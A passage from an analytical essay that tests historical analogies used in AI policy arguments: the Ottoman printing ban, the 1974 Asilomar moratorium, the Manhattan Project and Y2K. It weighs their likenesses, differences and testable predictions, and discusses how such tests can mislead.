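If the sultans had welcomed the printing press and their empire had then suffered two centuries of religious war, LeCun would probably have kept his conclusion and used another example, though only he can say. He believes roughly the same thing happened in Europe, and he still thinks the press was worth having.

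The argument also leaves out restrictions that did not stop learning. English law still required books to have a licence when Newton published his *Principia* in 1687. American biologists worked under compulsory federal guidelines from 1976, and their field flourished. Anyone who infers a general danger from the Ottoman example needs to explain both cases, though neither shows that restrictions are harmless.

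LeCun's argument might imply a dated prediction that over the next five years businesses will adopt AI more slowly in countries that restrict open models. Most safety advocates would expect the same, so if it came true, that wouldn't favour either side. The two sides disagree about whether the restrictions would prevent a serious attack, and the history of Ottoman printing yields no prediction about that.

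The Ottoman ban is mostly rhetorical as a warning against AI regulation. A weaker version of the warning, that people lose something when they go without a useful technology, is true but doesn't help a government decide which models to restrict.

### Asilomar as proof that a pause can work

The opposing argument is that biologists stopped some of their experiments in 1974, wrote safety rules and went back to work, so AI developers could do the same.

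The claim that the pause worked is true if "worked" means only that the pause held. Grace's findings count against the claim that it protected anyone, so the rest of the argument is worth testing only with the first meaning.

People who cite Asilomar often fail to name a causal link. That scientists once stopped is a fact about 1974, and it doesn't explain why they all complied. The likeliest reasons are that leading figures in a small field were worried, that they were waiting for a particular meeting and that they had almost nothing to sell. A list of likenesses and differences that meets May's minimum of three each looks something like this:

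| Biologists in 1974 | AI companies in 2026 | Does it break the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading scientists were worried | Many leading researchers are too | No |
| Few groups did the work | Few companies train the most powerful models | No |
| Nobody could safely learn by trial and error | The same is true of the worst dangers | No |
| They had almost nothing to sell | They have customers and investors | Yes, for a company that stops alone |
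| Nobody sued them for stopping together | Customers have sued over an alleged agreement to slow down | Yes, unless the law protects such agreements |
| The pause was to last until a conference | The 2023 proposal had no fixed end | Probably, but a new proposal could set one |

The differences are serious, but they are contingent in the sense Qadri and her co-authors use. A government could permit companies to agree on a slowdown, or impose one on all of them, and then no company would lose customers to a domestic rival by stopping. The analogy is therefore much better evidence for a pause under a common rule than for a voluntary one. It gives little reason to expect a pause to restrain foreign rivals, since the biologists' moratorium did nothing to restrain the Soviet weapons programme.

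If the moratorium had collapsed after a month, many safety advocates would presumably have concluded that voluntary pauses fail and that governments should step in. They would still have thought AI dangerous, and reasonably so, because that opinion never depended on Asilomar. But they ought to have become less confident that rival researchers can keep a voluntary pause.

If the moratorium's success makes someone more confident that rival researchers can generally keep such a pause, then, to be consistent, its failure would have to make them less confident. Suppose, with invented figures, that they start out 50% confident, and that the moratorium had a 60% chance of holding if researchers can generally keep such a pause and a 20% chance if they can't. Its overall chance of holding was then 40%. Its success raises their confidence to 75% (0.3/0.4), while its collapse would have lowered it to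 33% (0.2/0.6). Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these two results average out at the original 50%.

Comparable cases weaken the argument further. Szilard's campaign to keep fission results secret failed in Paris in 1939, and the leading AI labs ignored the 2023 request for a pause. Citing only the 1974 moratorium means selecting the most encouraging of the three cases.

Unlike the Ottoman argument, this one can produce a useful prediction. One such prediction is that by the end of 2027, at least three of the four companies whose leaders backed a slowdown in September 2026 will have kept to an agreed limit for six months. Suppose this has a 30% chance if what held the biologists together also works for AI companies, and a 5% chance if commercial competition is too strong. Someone who gave the first possibility a 50% chance should raise that to 86% if the prediction comes true, but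 lower it only to 42% if it doesn't. The drop is small because a court or government could prevent an agreement that the companies would have kept.

Asilomar works as evidence that a pause *can* hold, since one good example is enough for that, but it falls well short of showing that a pause in AI probably would. People who call it "proof" usually want to draw the stronger conclusion.

### The Manhattan Project and Y2K

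The argument for racing that draws on the Manhattan Project makes two causal claims, and the first does much better on the tests than the second. The first, that concentrated money and talent can produce a technology quickly, passes most of them. Its main weakness is the comparable case of Germany, which spent even more on its V-2 rockets without getting anything so decisive. The second, that the winner keeps its lead, was already doubtful in the 1940s, when the Soviet Union caught up in four years with the help of spies. It does yield a prediction that both sides can check. If leads last, the gap between the best American and Chinese models should have grown by the end of 2028, and if secrets leak as they did at Los Alamos, it shouldn't have. Until then, the analogy is informative about how fast a state can build something but close to rhetorical about whether that state will stay ahead.

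Safety advocates have good grounds for saying that the bomb's builders lost control of it. They lost it because people who want to stop a project have little influence once a government has committed to it. This applies to AI only in part, because the companies own their models and can decide not to release them, a choice DuPont never had with plutonium. The analogy is a good reason to agree in advance on what would make a project stop, which is Alexander's question again. But it doesn't show that the scientists could have prevented the bomb by refusing to build it, although some people who cite it imply that they could.

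The view of Y2K as a false alarm clearly passes one test, because Quiggin and the other sceptics predicted a quiet New Year before it happened. But their prediction was about a computer bug, so an accelerationist who applies the analogy to AI needs to explain why experts would exaggerate in both cases, for example because consultants profit from the fear. Without such an explanation, the analogy shows only that experts are sometimes wrong. Most people who use it don't offer an explanation, and they leave out warnings that proved right, such as the physicists' warning of a nuclear arms race.

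The opposite reading, that programmers prevented a disaster, is historically accurate for payroll and billing systems. Its link is also clear, but it depends on a fixed deadline and a simple test, which AI lacks. A law can't supply such a test, because researchers would first have to discover what a safe system looks like. Of the four readings, this one is probably the most historically accurate and the least applicable to AI.

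### When the tests mislead

People can apply tests like these selectively. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a nine-page memo on whether France's defeat in Vietnam was a useful analogy for America's war there. He listed many differences and almost no similarities. France had fought to keep a colony, while the United States was supporting an independent country. France had half a million troops in a major war that was unpopular at home, but the American commitment was small and voters had just re-elected the government overwhelmingly.

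Bundy's seemingly careful analysis depended on his choice of dates. He compared America in 1965 with France in 1954, when France was close to defeat. The two wars would have looked much more alike if he had chosen the France of 1950 or 1951, before the heavy casualties. The New York Review of Books suggests that he might also have asked whether America in 1968 would come to resemble France in 1954, as it did. Someone comparing AI with the atomic bomb can likewise choose 1942, 1945 or 1949.

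May's minimum would have helped here, because a list with hardly any likenesses suggests that its author stopped looking. Bartha's sceptical critic is a better safeguard. If an accelerationist lists the likenesses and differences for Asilomar and a safety advocate does so for the Ottomans, each has a reason to find what the other would leave out. Both should also face the same standard, because it is easy to demand a dated prediction from an opponent while accepting a general impression from an ally.

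The question about a different ending is the easiest to answer wrongly, on purpose or by mistake, because people can't observe what they would have thought. They can answer it more reliably about the future. In the swine flu study, Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to write down their assumptions before the decision, where everyone could see them and remember them afterwards. Someone who cites Asilomar today could likewise write down how many broken agreements would change their mind.

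Even people who apply these tests honestly can accept an analogy that turns out to be false. A 19th-century physicist could have asked most of these questions about the argument that light travels through an ether and found no fault. Water and sound waves do travel through a medium, the link was clear, and nobody knew of a critical difference or an obvious example of a wave without a medium. Norton's point is that only further research into light could show what was wrong. Tests of AI analogies depend just as much on what people know about AI at the time.

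An analogy that fails may still raise a useful question. Heat isn't a fluid, but treating it as one helped physicists develop the theory of how heat spreads. The Ottoman sultans may never have banned printing to protect calligraphers, but LeCun's question about whom a ban on AI would protect is still worth asking. For example, a licence that only large companies can afford might protect them from competitors, whether or not it improves safety.

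The opposite mistake is to draw more from an analogy than it supports, even when it passes the tests. Neustadt and May supported Truman's decision to send troops to Korea, but his comparison with the 1930s justified at most driving the invaders back across the border. He sent his forces on into North Korea, and China entered the war. Likewise, evidence from the Manhattan Project that concentrated spending gets quick results settles only one premise of the argument for racing to build AI.
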